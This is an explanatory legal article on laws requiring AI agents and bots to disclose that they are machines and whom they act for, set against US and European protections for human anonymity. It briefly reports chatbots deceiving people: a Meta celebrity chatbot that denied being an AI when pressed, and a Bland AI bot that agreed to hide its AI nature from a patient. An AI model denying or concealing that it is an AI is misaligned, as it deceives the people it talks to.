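# Mandatory identity disclosure for AI agents and the right of humans to stay anonymous

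## Background: what a machine can be made to reveal, and how the law protects anonymous people

Mandatory identity disclosure for AI agents is a legal duty to disclose that people are dealing with software, and sometimes also who runs it or whom it acts for. Laws and bills apply this duty to bots, which are automated online accounts or programs, though each law defines the term differently. They increasingly also cover AI agents, which are systems that browse, write to people or buy things with little step-by-step direction.

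Unlike machines, people may publish or campaign anonymously in the United States and, with more qualifications, in Europe, and courts have struck down laws that required them to give their names. Disclosure duties that bind only machines can still affect this human anonymity, partly because an agent usually acts for somebody, so a question put to the agent can expose the person behind it. Also, nobody can reliably tell over the phone or in a comment thread whether they are dealing with a machine or a person.

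### Three disclosures in one phone call

An AI agent might phone a clinic to book an appointment for a patient. The patient is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. The company that runs the agent and sells the booking service is its operator. The law could entitle the receptionist to quite different kinds of information.

When a patient's AI agent phones a receptionist, AI disclosure tells the receptionist only that the caller is a machine. One sentence at the start of the call is enough. The receptionist can then speak more plainly, ask for a human or hang up. The sentence reveals nothing about the patient, because every patient's agent could use the same one.

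Operator disclosure reveals who runs the agent, so the clinic knows whom to complain to if the agent rings forty times in an hour or books slots that nobody turns up for. How much it reveals about the patient depends on the operator. The name of a company with a million customers reveals almost nothing about her, while the name of a small charity for people with HIV reveals a lot. A patient who runs the agent on her own laptop is both operator and principal, so operator disclosure names her.

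Principal disclosure reveals whom the agent is calling for. If the clinic treats infertility or addiction, the patient's name and the fact of the call may together be everything she wanted to keep private. The clinic will need her name before it treats her, but she may first want to ask about the price or the wait, and she could do that without giving her name if she made the call herself. A rule that sent her name to a log or a public register would also reveal it to many others besides the clinic.

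### Anonymous to whom?

Anonymity means acting without being identifiable to a particular party, so a person can be anonymous to one party and identifiable to another. Someone who comments on a newspaper's website under an invented name is anonymous to the readers, but the newspaper may well hold their email address, and a court may be able to order the newspaper to hand it over.

A pseudonym is a lasting name, other than the legal one, that lets others recognise the same actor again. James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay signed the Federalist Papers "Publius", and readers could follow Publius from essay to essay without knowing who he was. Unlinkability means that an observer cannot connect two actions by the same person, and people who use a pseudonym give it up on purpose. A disclosure rule can take it away, and so do damage, without requiring a name. Suppose the patient's agent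 phones a fertility clinic on Monday and a divorce lawyer on Tuesday, and gives the same serial number both times but not her name. Anyone who sees both call logs knows that the calls were made for one person, and if a third call with that number reveals her name, they can connect it to all three.

### Unsigned leaflets and unregistered canvassers

American protection for anonymous speech rests on the First Amendment, which restrains governments but leaves private platforms free to require real names. The main cases concern leaflets and door-to-door canvassing. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles ordinance that banned distributing a handbill anywhere unless it bore the names and addresses of the people who produced it and those who had it distributed. Handbills issued under the name of a fictitious person or club also had to carry the true names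 of those behind them. Talley had given out leaflets calling for a boycott of merchants whose suppliers refused equal employment to Black, Mexican and Asian workers. The leaflets named an organisation and gave a post-office box and a telephone number, but the city court found that insufficient and fined him $10.

Justice Black, writing for the majority, cited the English licensing laws and the case of John Lilburne, whom the authorities whipped and pilloried for refusing to answer questions about the secret distribution of books. He observed that persecuted groups had often been able to criticise their rulers only anonymously. He based his legal argument on the Court's recent holding that states sometimes may not require that members of groups that spread ideas be publicly identified, because fear of reprisal could deter peaceful discussion. Black found the same defect in the handbill ordinance.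 The city's lawyers defended the ordinance as a way to trace fraud, false advertising and libel, but it covered every handbill, and Black left open whether a narrower law could stand.

Justice Clark dissented, joined by two colleagues. He objected that Talley had offered no evidence that anyone would harm him, and that the Constitution "says nothing about freedom of anonymous speech". He counted thirty-six states with laws against anonymous election literature and cited as an example section 3599.09 of the Ohio code, which came before the Court thirty-five years later.

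The case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax to people attending a meeting at a middle school in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A school official who supported the tax told her that unsigned leaflets broke Ohio's election law, but she handed out more the next evening. Voters rejected the tax twice before passing it on the third attempt. Five months after it passed, the same official filed a complaint, and the state elections commission fined her $100. She died during the litigation, and her executor continued it.

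Because Ohio's statute regulated political speech directly, the Court applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. Ohio cited its interest in informing voters. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, replied that an author's name is part of a document's content, which the author may include or omit like any other part (an argument that comes up again over California's bot disclosure law). He added that the name of a private citizen unknown to the reader adds little. He gave more weight to Ohio's other interest, preventing fraud and libel. But Ohio already punished false campaign statements directly, and the ban also covered leaflets, like McIntyre's, that nobody had accused of being false. The state also had not explained why it could enforce those direct prohibitions more easily against anonymous authors than against wrongdoers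 who print a false name and address. Stevens called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority", a phrase later writers tend to remember.

Justice Ginsburg's short concurrence is equally important for agents. She read the decision as leaving open whether a state could, in larger circumstances than a local leafleteer's, require a speaker "to disclose its interest by disclosing its identity", which is very close to principal disclosure.

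The third case shows why the audience matters. Stratton, a village in Ohio, required anyone promoting a cause door to door to get a permit from the mayor's office first. The permit was free, and the office apparently issued it routinely. Applicants had to give their name, home address, where they had lived for the past five years, affiliation and purpose on a form, then carry the permit and show it to any police officer or resident who asked. A local congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses refused to apply, saying they took their authority to preach from Scripture. The village lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society of New York v. Village of Stratton* (2002).

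Stevens, again writing for the majority, reasoned that a canvasser who is a stranger to the householder remains anonymous even in plain sight, and loses that anonymity when the canvasser's name goes into a file at the mayor's office that the public can inspect. He rejected a lower court's view that canvassers have little anonymity to lose because going to the door already reveals part of who they are. He also objected that some people would rather stay silent than ask an official for permission to speak, and that a permit rule prevents anyone from crossing the street on impulse on a Saturday to urge a neighbour to vote against the mayor.

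The ordinance also served its purposes poorly. Criminals could knock and ask for directions or pose as census takers. They could also register under a false name, because the village had no procedure for checking identities. Residents who disliked callers could put up a "No Solicitation" sign, which the ordinance already enforced. Stevens acknowledged that a rule limited to commercial dealings and requests for money might have suited the village's interest in preventing fraud. This concession is as important as the holding for agents that sell things or book services.

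### Money, petitions and age checks

The Court has accepted compelled disclosure in campaign finance. In *McIntyre*, Stevens distinguished *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which had upheld a requirement to report independent campaign spending above a threshold to the Federal Election Commission. He wrote that a spending report reveals far less about a person's thinking than a signed leaflet does, and that in elections for office the government has a compelling interest in deterring donors who expect favours in return.

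In 2009, opponents of a Washington State law that extended the rights of domestic partners, including same-sex couples, collected more than 137,000 signatures to force a referendum. State law treated the petition as a public record, and signers sued after two groups announced that they would post the names online in searchable form. In *Doe #1 v. Reed* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the First Amendment applies because signing a petition expresses a political view, but held that releasing names from referendum petitions is in general lawful. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that disclosure helps protect the integrity of the process, since state officials ordinarily checked only 3 to 5 percent of signatures and publication lets people discover that somebody has forged theirs. He also spoke of exacting scrutiny, but required only a "substantial relation" to a "sufficiently important"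 interest, which is easier for a government to meet than the test Ohio failed.

Under Roberts's opinion, signers of a particular petition can still block disclosure if they show a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals. Justice Alito, who joined the decision, doubted that this exception would help much in practice, because voters need to know before they sign that their names will stay private. His doubt gained some support when the U.S. Supreme Court, in a brief order in *Doe v. Reed* (2011), refused the challengers an injunction without giving reasons. Alito dissented, recalling the Court's assurance the year before that signers could seek this exception.

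All of these cases concern speech or political participation. The patient whose agent calls a clinic is barely doing either, if at all, and it would be a stretch to read *McIntyre* as entitling her to book a medical appointment without giving her name. Her protection would have to come mostly from privacy and health law. The cases are more relevant to an agent that posts political comments for her.

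More recently, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this protection in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas age-verification law by six votes to three. The 2023 law, H.B. 1181, requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. Sites must use government-issued identification or a commercially reasonable method that relies on transactional data, and face penalties of up to $10,000 a day. EFF (2024), a digital-rights group, had argued in a brief to the Court that age checks burden adults' right to be anonymous online. According to the official syllabus, a summary that precedes the opinion, "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification".

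The decision depended on the level of scrutiny. In 1997 and 2004 the Court had applied strict scrutiny, which requires the least restrictive means available, to federal laws meant to keep children from seeing sexual material online. Justice Thomas distinguished those laws on the ground that they effectively banned protected material for adults too. He reasoned that Texas was regulating speech that minors have no right to see, and that the burden on adults of proving their age was incidental. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which does not require a state to choose the least intrusive method. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), Justice Kagan replied in dissent that an adult must now give information about private viewing habits to a website operator, who might sell it, lose it to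 hackers or receive a subpoena for it. The privacy group EPIC, in *Supreme Court Rules that Government Can Impose Age Verification Requirements* (2025), complained that the decision gives legislatures too little incentive to require methods that protect privacy.

Lower courts began citing the ruling within weeks. By late August 2025, the Congressional Research Service reported, the Seventh Circuit had sent back a challenge to a nearly identical Indiana law with directions to rule for the state. The Eighth Circuit had cited the ruling in upholding a ban on referring minors for gender-transition procedures, an issue far from the original case. It remained unsettled whether the ruling supports age checks for other kinds of content or for social media as a whole.

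*Paxton* does not overrule the leaflet cases, and its holding is about reading rather than speaking. But under its reasoning, if the state may exclude one class of user, the inconvenience and exposure that a check imposes on everyone else can count as incidental. A government that wanted websites to check that users are human would surely cite it. The analogy is weak in one respect, because Thomas relied heavily on a long tradition of age limits for sexual material, and there is no comparable tradition of asking people to prove they are human.

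### Europe and the United Nations

International human rights law starts from a similar concern but relies more openly on balancing. In a 2015 report to the Human Rights Council, David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, wrote that encryption and anonymity give people the privacy they need to hold opinions and express them online, and that both deserve strong protection. He argued that any restriction must be based on law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim, and that blanket bans fail this test. He urged states not to make identification a condition of using online services or require SIM card registration. Such reports do not bind governments.

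The European Court of Human Rights binds the states that have joined the European Convention. Its judgment in *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft mbH v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021) is the closest European counterpart to the American cases. The company publishes the newspaper *Der Standard* and runs a forum on its website. Users register with a name and an email address, which other readers do not see. Some users posted harsh remarks about right-wing politicians, who asked for the commenters' details in order to sue. The newspaper removed the comments but would not identify the commenters, and Austria's Supreme Court ordered it to do so.

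The Strasbourg judges rejected the newspaper's claim that the commenters were journalistic sources, because the commenters had addressed the public and not a journalist. They still found a violation of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. They reasoned that losing anonymity would deter users from joining in debate, and that the comments, though offensive, were part of a political discussion and did not amount to hate speech or incitement. The Austrian courts had ordered disclosure without weighing these considerations against the politicians' interest in their reputations. The judgment does not create an absolute right to anonymity, and the Austrian courts might have been free to order disclosure if they had weighed the interests properly. It also accepts as normal that a platform knows who a commenter is when readers do not.

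### Declare or prove

Requiring an AI to disclose that it is a machine conflicts little with either legal tradition, because the disclosure doesn't name anyone. The problem is enforcement, because a rule that applies only to machines requires some way to tell them from people.

Lawmakers can rely on operators to declare their agents. The booking company in the example will probably comply, since it has a reputation and an address, but a fraudster who sends an agent to impersonate patients will not. Stevens counted the same weakness against the Ohio and Stratton laws, because anyone bent on deceit could give a false name. It weighs less against AI disclosure, which burdens honest operators so little. But AI disclosure has a side effect that the leaflet laws did not have to the same degree. Once the receptionist is used to hearing honest operators' agents announce themselves, an undeclared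 agent is more easily taken for a human.

Alternatively, the law can require people to prove that they are human. This would address machines that don't disclose what they are, but it would also place a duty on everyone the rule was supposed to leave alone. If the proof is an identity document, anonymous commenters must identify themselves, as they would on a form at the mayor's office. Software that guesses from typing rhythm or word choice doesn't remove the problem, because it makes mistakes, and people it wrongly flags must then prove that they are human. Whether they can do so without giving a name is partly a technical question, and cryptographers have proposed ways to do it. Even a perfect proof would establish only that a human passed the check, and that person could then hand the account to a machine.

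## California's bot disclosure law and the attempt to widen it

In 2018 California passed the first state law requiring some bots to disclose that they are bots. The law, Senator Robert Hertzberg's SB 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019. Hertzberg was responding partly to Russian bots' interference in the 2016 election and partly to the sale of fake followers. According to *Bots* (2018), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis for a hearing on the bill, the company Devumi held about 3.5 million automated accounts and had used them to sell more than 200 million Twitter followers. At least 55,000 of the accounts used the names, pictures or other details of real Twitter users.

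The law requires only AI disclosure, so an account that clearly tells people it is a bot complies without naming its operator or principal.

### What a prosecutor must prove

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts and other activity come entirely, or almost entirely, from something other than a person. Someone who writes her own posts and schedules a few for the weekend is not running a bot. The law defines "online" as on a public-facing website or application, so it almost certainly doesn't cover the agent that phoned the clinic in the earlier example.

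Using a bot is unlawful only if the person using it intends to mislead another person in California about its artificial identity, for the purpose of "knowingly deceiving the person about the ...". The deception must also be meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

SB 1001 bans a kind of deception, and an operator can avoid liability with a disclosure that is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people that they are dealing with a bot. An operator with no deceptive purpose can leave a bot unlabelled. An operator whose labelled bot makes false claims about a product is not liable under SB 1001, but California's false advertising law still applies.

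The statute's ban applies to bots that communicate "online", a term with no size limit, so a deceptive sales bot breaks the law on a small gardening forum as well as on Facebook. The statute also defines an "online platform" as a site or application with at least 10 million monthly visitors or users in the United States, but it otherwise uses that term only in a clause saying that the law imposes no duty on platforms' service providers, such as web hosts. EFF mistook the definition for a limit on the whole law when it praised the signed bill for sparing small businesses and community forums.

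### Three accounts

Suppose a skincare company runs an automated account called Dana, which has a photograph and a life story and replies to people who complain of dry skin. If the account says Dana has used the company's cream for years, it meets every element of the offence. If it gives only accurate prices and ingredients, the case is harder, because the only falsehood is the impression that Dana is a real woman.

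A political bot can raise the same difficulty. An automated account might pose as a local voter, quote a candidate's voting record accurately and urge people to vote against her. It would be hiding what it is and trying to influence a vote, but it would not be deceiving anyone about the record. On the plainest reading of the law, running one such account, or a thousand, would be legal.

A prosecutor might argue that a bot that hides its nature also deceives people about content, citing *McIntyre*, where the Supreme Court treated an author's name as part of a document's content. This reading would make the statute's words about content redundant, which courts try to avoid. It would also give the defence its best constitutional argument, that if a speaker's identity is content, an order to disclose it is an order to change the message.

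The third account belongs to a man who asks a chatbot for forty comments on a rent-control measure and pastes them in himself, one at a time. SB 1001 does not cover him because his account is not automated and each post results from something he did. Covering him would require asking people how they write their posts.

### How the bill lost its platform duties

Hertzberg's early drafts went much further. The March 2018 version covered software that a reasonable person could not tell from a human, and would have banned its undisclosed use with intent to mislead, whatever the purpose. Platforms, defined as sites with at least 50 million monthly American visitors or users, would have had to let users report suspected bots, then investigate and decide whether to label or remove each one. They had to respond promptly, which the bill defined as within 72 hours. They would also have had to send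 the state Attorney General regular reports.

In an April letter to a Senate committee, EFF (2018) predicted that trolls would use the reporting system against their opponents. Trolls had already used platforms' own rules this way, and EFF's examples of targets included Muslim civil rights leaders, democracy activists in Vietnam and Black Lives Matter activists. A platform with three days to decide would have little reason to investigate when it could attach a label instead. EFF added that a label can also silence people, since its purpose is to make readers discount what the account posts.

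In a second letter, in May, EFF argued that the state could hardly enforce the bill without unmasking the people behind accounts. Platforms guess whether an account is automated from internet addresses, mouse movements and the timing of keystrokes. These methods can mistake people for bots if they use privacy tools such as VPNs or Tor, or if they have disabilities and dictate their posts. After the bill became law, EFF wrote that a platform could have demanded identity verification from any human who contested a bot label. People who had taken the most trouble to hide their identity would then have been among the most likely to have to prove it.

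EFF won most of what it asked for. In June 2018 the California Legislature removed the duties on platforms, added the requirement of a purpose to deceive about content, and limited the bill to sales and votes. In August it replaced the definition of a bot, which had covered accounts "on an online platform". The new definition omitted those words, and the same amendment gave "online platform" its threshold of 10 million, which is why the threshold now has so little effect.

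The narrower law still depends on someone identifying which accounts are automated. EFF's Jeremy Gillula, quoted in Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb*, did not want governments to be able to do this. He said they would need to know where, when and how people made every post, which would end anonymous speech online.

### Compelled speech

*Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) offers the fullest constitutional critique. It treats a disclosure rule as compelled speech, because the rule makes the person behind a bot say something they would otherwise leave out. American courts are fairly tolerant of compelled speech in commerce but much less so elsewhere.

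The leading commercial case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost, and the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to add that they might still owe costs. Under that ruling, a state may require sellers to include factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the rule reasonably relates to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. A requirement to disclose that the seller's representative is a bot seems to meet that test easily.

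*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018) (*NIFLA*) makes it less certain that *Zauderer* applies to SB 1001. The case, decided while SB 1001 was before the legislature, concerned another California law, which required licensed pregnancy centres to tell patients about publicly funded services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services and abortion is a controversial subject.

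The other notice in *NIFLA* is closer to a bot disclosure. Unlicensed centres had to say that they had no medical licence, which, like "I am not human", is a short, true statement about the speaker. The Court found that this requirement would fail even under *Zauderer*. California had shown only a hypothetical harm, and its detailed rules for the notice, which could require it in thirteen languages, were too burdensome. SB 1001 looks safer on both points. It applies only to people who set out to deceive, and the legislature removed the draft's rules on type size and on how many seconds a notice must stay on screen.

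Lamo and Calo accept that a rule confined to commercial bots would probably survive a legal challenge, and that protecting elections can justify a rule for bots that campaign. They object mainly to rules for all bots everywhere. An artist may want followers to wonder whether a person is behind @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posts story ideas, and it is hard to see what public interest a label would serve there. But narrowing a law to sales and elections makes it depend on the subject of the speech, so the state cannot defend it as a neutral rule about the manner of speaking. The law-review comment *I Smell a Bot* suggests expanding the commercial part of SB 1001 so that the law no longer appears to target political content.

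Lamo and Calo also doubt that labels would do much about political bots, because the harm comes from the number of accounts. Thousands of accounts can make a candidate look popular or flood a hashtag whether or not they are labelled as bots. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* is similarly sceptical and adds that labels will not teach anyone to think critically about what they read. The objection about numbers seems overstated. Lamo and Calo themselves warn that labels would let platforms and foreign governments sort and block bot speech as a category. If so, platforms could also exclude labelled accounts when measuring popularity, which would address some of that harm.

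Their argument about enforcement is stronger. They imagine an account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician, who suspects a bot and complains to a prosecutor. The prosecutor can test the suspicion only by pursuing whoever is behind the account. If it is a bot, the platform must name the operator. If a woman writes the posts herself, she must come forward to prove it, losing her anonymity even though she has broken no law. The platform or a trusted third party might vouch for her, but the prosecutor could disregard their word.

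In 2019, Lamo and Calo also wrote that people might still prove they were human by holding a conversation, since chatbots were poor at it. Conversation is no longer much help as proof. *Bots* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of the later bill to widen the law, cites an experiment with 1,000 participants in which most could not tell a bot's social media posts from a human's.

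SB 1001 sets no test for when an anonymous account can be unmasked, but courts could adapt one that Lamo and Calo describe from defamation cases. Under New Jersey's *Dendrite* standard, a plaintiff who wants to unmask an anonymous critic must try to notify the critic, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for every element of the claim. The judge then weighs the harm on each side. A prosecutor held to a similar standard could not unmask an account just because a politician suspected it was a bot.

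### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Some defenders of disclosure rules answer that a machine's output is not protected speech. The best-known ruling on this came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a teenage boy who killed himself after exchanges with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold that the output was speech, writing that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Mintz, 2025).

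Her order was narrower than that line suggests. She was not prepared to decide the question "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports, and she let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's output. The case settled in January 2026, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*, so no higher court reviewed the question. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, called her analysis cursory. One critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that, without protection for outputs, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders.

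A later ruling on personalised feeds went further. In August 2026, a judge refused to block California's limits on such feeds for minors, calling the feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The ruling may not apply to chatbots, because they compose their own sentences rather than arrange posts that others wrote.

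The Assembly committee took up the question in 2025, after EFF again objected to a disclosure rule for all bots. The committee distinguished a scripted program, whose messages a person has written in advance, from a system trained on data, whose output its programmers cannot fully predict. It relied on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which she suggested that technology can weaken the connection between an automated decision and the rights of the people behind it. The committee conceded that some bots follow a person's message so closely that restricting them restricts that person. It also pointed out that a disclosure rule does not limit what a bot can discuss once it has disclosed that it is a bot.

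The distinction gives defenders only limited help. A campaign that instructs a language model to argue for a ballot measure is speaking through it, even if nobody on the campaign wrote the sentences. The woman with the grudge is a human speaker whatever courts decide about machines, so the danger of unmasking her remains.

The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, defended California's bill against the view that any regulation of bot speech is unconstitutional, but agreed that some versions were flawed. EFF accepted in 2018 that the state might validly require labels on bots used on a large scale to win votes.

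### AB 410

In 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson proposed the general rule that EFF had resisted. Her bill, AB 410, dropped the limit to sales and votes and required no intent to deceive. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025), under the amended text anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously would have to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead anyone about what it was.

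The duty to answer truthfully addressed chatbots that deny being AI despite an opening label. The committee quoted tests by the magazine *Wired* of Meta chatbots modelled on celebrities, which had a notice beneath the avatar identifying them as AI. When the testers asked one, a chef called Max, whether it was an AI, it replied that it was "the real deal" and continued to deny being an AI when they pressed it.

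The bill defined a bot as an automated account or application that a reasonable person could believe is human, and whose actions or posts are substantially all the output of generative AI. This is often wider than the definition in SB 1001 because it covers applications as well as accounts. But it is also narrower in an important way, because it would exclude a network of simple programs repeating slogans written by a person, much like the bots of 2016. Earlier wording had covered both such programs and generative AI, but the final amendment kept only generative AI.

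Of the three accounts described earlier, AB 410 would cover Dana and the truthful political bot if they ran on generative AI without human supervision. It would probably still not cover the man pasting comments, because he does the communicating himself. It had no exception for art and, like SB 1001, no procedure for people mistaken for bots.

The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), the bill's amended text, let the Attorney General and local prosecutors seek injunctions and a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. It did not specify whether each message, each conversation or each person misled counted as a violation. For an operator whose bot talks to a million people, the penalty could be trivial or ruinous depending on how violations are counted. The bill also deleted the exemption for platforms' service providers, so these providers would have to comply when they used their own bots.

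By then the bill faced little organised resistance. Microsoft supported it, the Assembly passed it by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13 to 0. In *Bots* (2025), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations warned of unknown and possibly significant costs to the courts, at about $10,500 in staff time for a full court day. On 29 August the committee held the bill under submission, which usually stops a bill without a vote on its merits. Cost may have been the reason, but the committee's analysis does not establish that. LegiScan's tracking page, *Bots* (2025), lists no later action. The Senate could have revived the bill until the two-year session ended on 31 August 2026.

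### Companion chatbots, Maine and Utah

California did enact a narrower rule in 2025, SB 243, which covers companion chatbots that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes ordinary customer service bots. The operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into believing they were talking to a human. Nobody has to prove the operator's intent, which is the hardest part of a case under SB 1001. The threshold for requiring notice is slightly higher than AB 410's, which was met if a reasonable person *could* believe the bot was human.

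Under SB 243, an operator that knows a user is a minor must in any case disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and must repeat the reminder at least every three hours during continued use. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

Maine applied a similar test to commerce in 2025, barring businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear notice. Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, requires a business using generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the customer clearly asks. Members of regulated occupations must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as those involving sensitive personal information and medical or financial advice.

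Utah's rule places little burden on businesses, but it protects only customers who already suspect they are talking to a chatbot. None of these laws requires the company to say which customers its chatbot serves or requires customers to prove that they are human.

### Enforcement and the cost of telling customers

SB 1001 does not give private people a right to sue under it. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* points to the state's unfair competition law as an alternative for regulators and plaintiffs. The Attorney General and some local prosecutors can use that law, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. A customer who bought Dana's cream might qualify, but a voter deceived by a bot usually would not, so enforcing SB 1001's election provisions depends almost entirely on public officials. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited no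 case brought under SB 1001 when it reviewed the law in 2025, six years after the law took effect.

Sellers have had a strong reason not to disclose their bots. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80 percent. Customers became curt and judged the same software less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

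The result is old for this technology, and it concerned highly scripted sales calls. Customers who had used chatbots before reacted less badly, so the penalty may well have shrunk as chatbots have become common. A company may also fear that disclosing that a chatbot is an AI would weaken customers' emotional connection to it. The Assembly committee cites a 2023 study by Anouk Bergner, Christian Hildebrand and Gerald Häubl as showing that people can form such connections even with chatbots that take coffee orders. The committee also describes a test in which a customer service bot from Bland AI, making a mock call for a dermatology office, readily agreed to hide from a patient that it was an AI.

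Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the bot later in the call reduced the loss of sales. Utah's rule allows this delay unless the customer asks whether they are talking to a bot. AB 410 would have prohibited it by requiring disclosure at first contact, before the customer had formed an opinion of the caller.

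## The European Union's duty on AI agents to say what they are and whom they act for

The European Union already requires disclosure at first contact, as AB 410 would have done in California. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires companies to build AI systems so that people who deal with them directly learn that they are dealing with an AI. Two weeks before that date, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines under which AI agents must also disclose whom they act for. Article 50 contains no such duty and the guidelines are not binding, so it is uncertain whether EU law requires agents to disclose whom they act for.

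### A duty on whoever makes the agent

Article 50(1) binds the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service in the EU under their own name. The booking company in the clinic example is a provider if it built the agent and sells it under its own brand. A clinic that buys an answering agent from a software firm is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority, and the duty to disclose stays with the software firm. Article 50(1) therefore places no duty on a business that instructs a bought-in agent to deny being a machine, though the business may well breach consumer law by doing so. SB 1001, by contrast, binds the person who uses the bot.

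In other respects the European rule is much wider than SB 1001. It does not require an intent to deceive, is not limited to sales and votes, and covers phone calls. Article 50(5) adds that the information must be clear and must reach people at the latest when they first interact with the system. The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains the Guidelines, applies this deadline to each person separately, so if the receptionist hands the phone to a nurse, the agent must tell the nurse too. One prominent notice is usually enough, but merely calling the agent an "assistant" does not count as notice. The agent must also disclose what it is when asked, as under AB 410.

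Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities, who decide whether to act.

### Paragraph 31

The European Commission (2026) published draft guidelines for consultation in May 2026. In the paragraph on agents, it asked only that they disclose themselves as agents. The consultation closed on 3 June. The principal rule first appeared in the version of 20 July, C(2026) 5054, in a longer paragraph numbered 31, so people who commented on the May draft had not seen it.

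Paragraph 31 applies to agents that can interact with people while making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating contracts or buying things. Providers must design these agents to disclose both their artificial nature and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The European Commission says this is because people need to know where a communication comes from and that somebody has delegated authority to the agent, and because somebody must answer for the consequences. The rule also covers chains of agents, so the booking company could not avoid it by having one agent plan the call and another make it.

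Providers often cannot know in advance whether an agent will meet a person or only another program. In such cases, they should design the agent "at the architecture level", and instruct it, to "disclose itself as such" wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. An employee who answers for a company counts as a person. "As such" most naturally means "as an AI agent", so a provider could argue that in these uncertain cases the agent need not also say whom it acts for. A cautious provider will still build in both disclosures.

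Agents should also disclose that they are AI to the people instructing them, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorising a purchase. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* merges this with the rule on disclosing whom agents act for, and describes agents as having to reaffirm whom they act for at those steps. But in the Commission's text the reminder goes to the patient, who presumably already knows that the agent acts for her.

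### How much legal weight the rule has

Article 50(1) does not mention a principal. The Guidelines list only the other party's artificial, non-human nature as the content of a notice, and they leave disclosures about anything other than AI origin to consumer and data protection law. Paragraph 31 is therefore hard to reconcile with Article 50(1) or with the rest of the Guidelines.

The Commission's better argument rests on the Article's purpose. According to the Act's preamble, disclosure should let people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust a system's output. A shopper who hears an agent praise a mattress can hardly judge that without knowing whether the agent works for the manufacturer. But a court uses purpose to choose between possible meanings of a text. The words "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" are difficult to read as requiring an agent to say whom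 it acts for, so the objection looks stronger than the defence.

Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird raised a version of it before the principal rule existed. Writing on Conventus Law about the May draft, he observed that the Act never uses the word "agent", and that the Commission had considered adding provisions on agents through a package of amendments but decided against it. The Commission was now, he wrote, using guidance to settle a question the legislation had left open. He still expected national authorities to follow the guidelines closely. The Irish firm William Fry expected the same of the July text. The firm's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* calls that text a "decisively agentic reading" and repeats the principal rule, but does not discuss how much an agent must reveal about the person.

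The questions and answers in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* mention agents but leave out the rule on disclosing whom they act for. So does *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, an explainer from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A provider that relied on either would build an agent that discloses that it is an AI but not whom it acts for.

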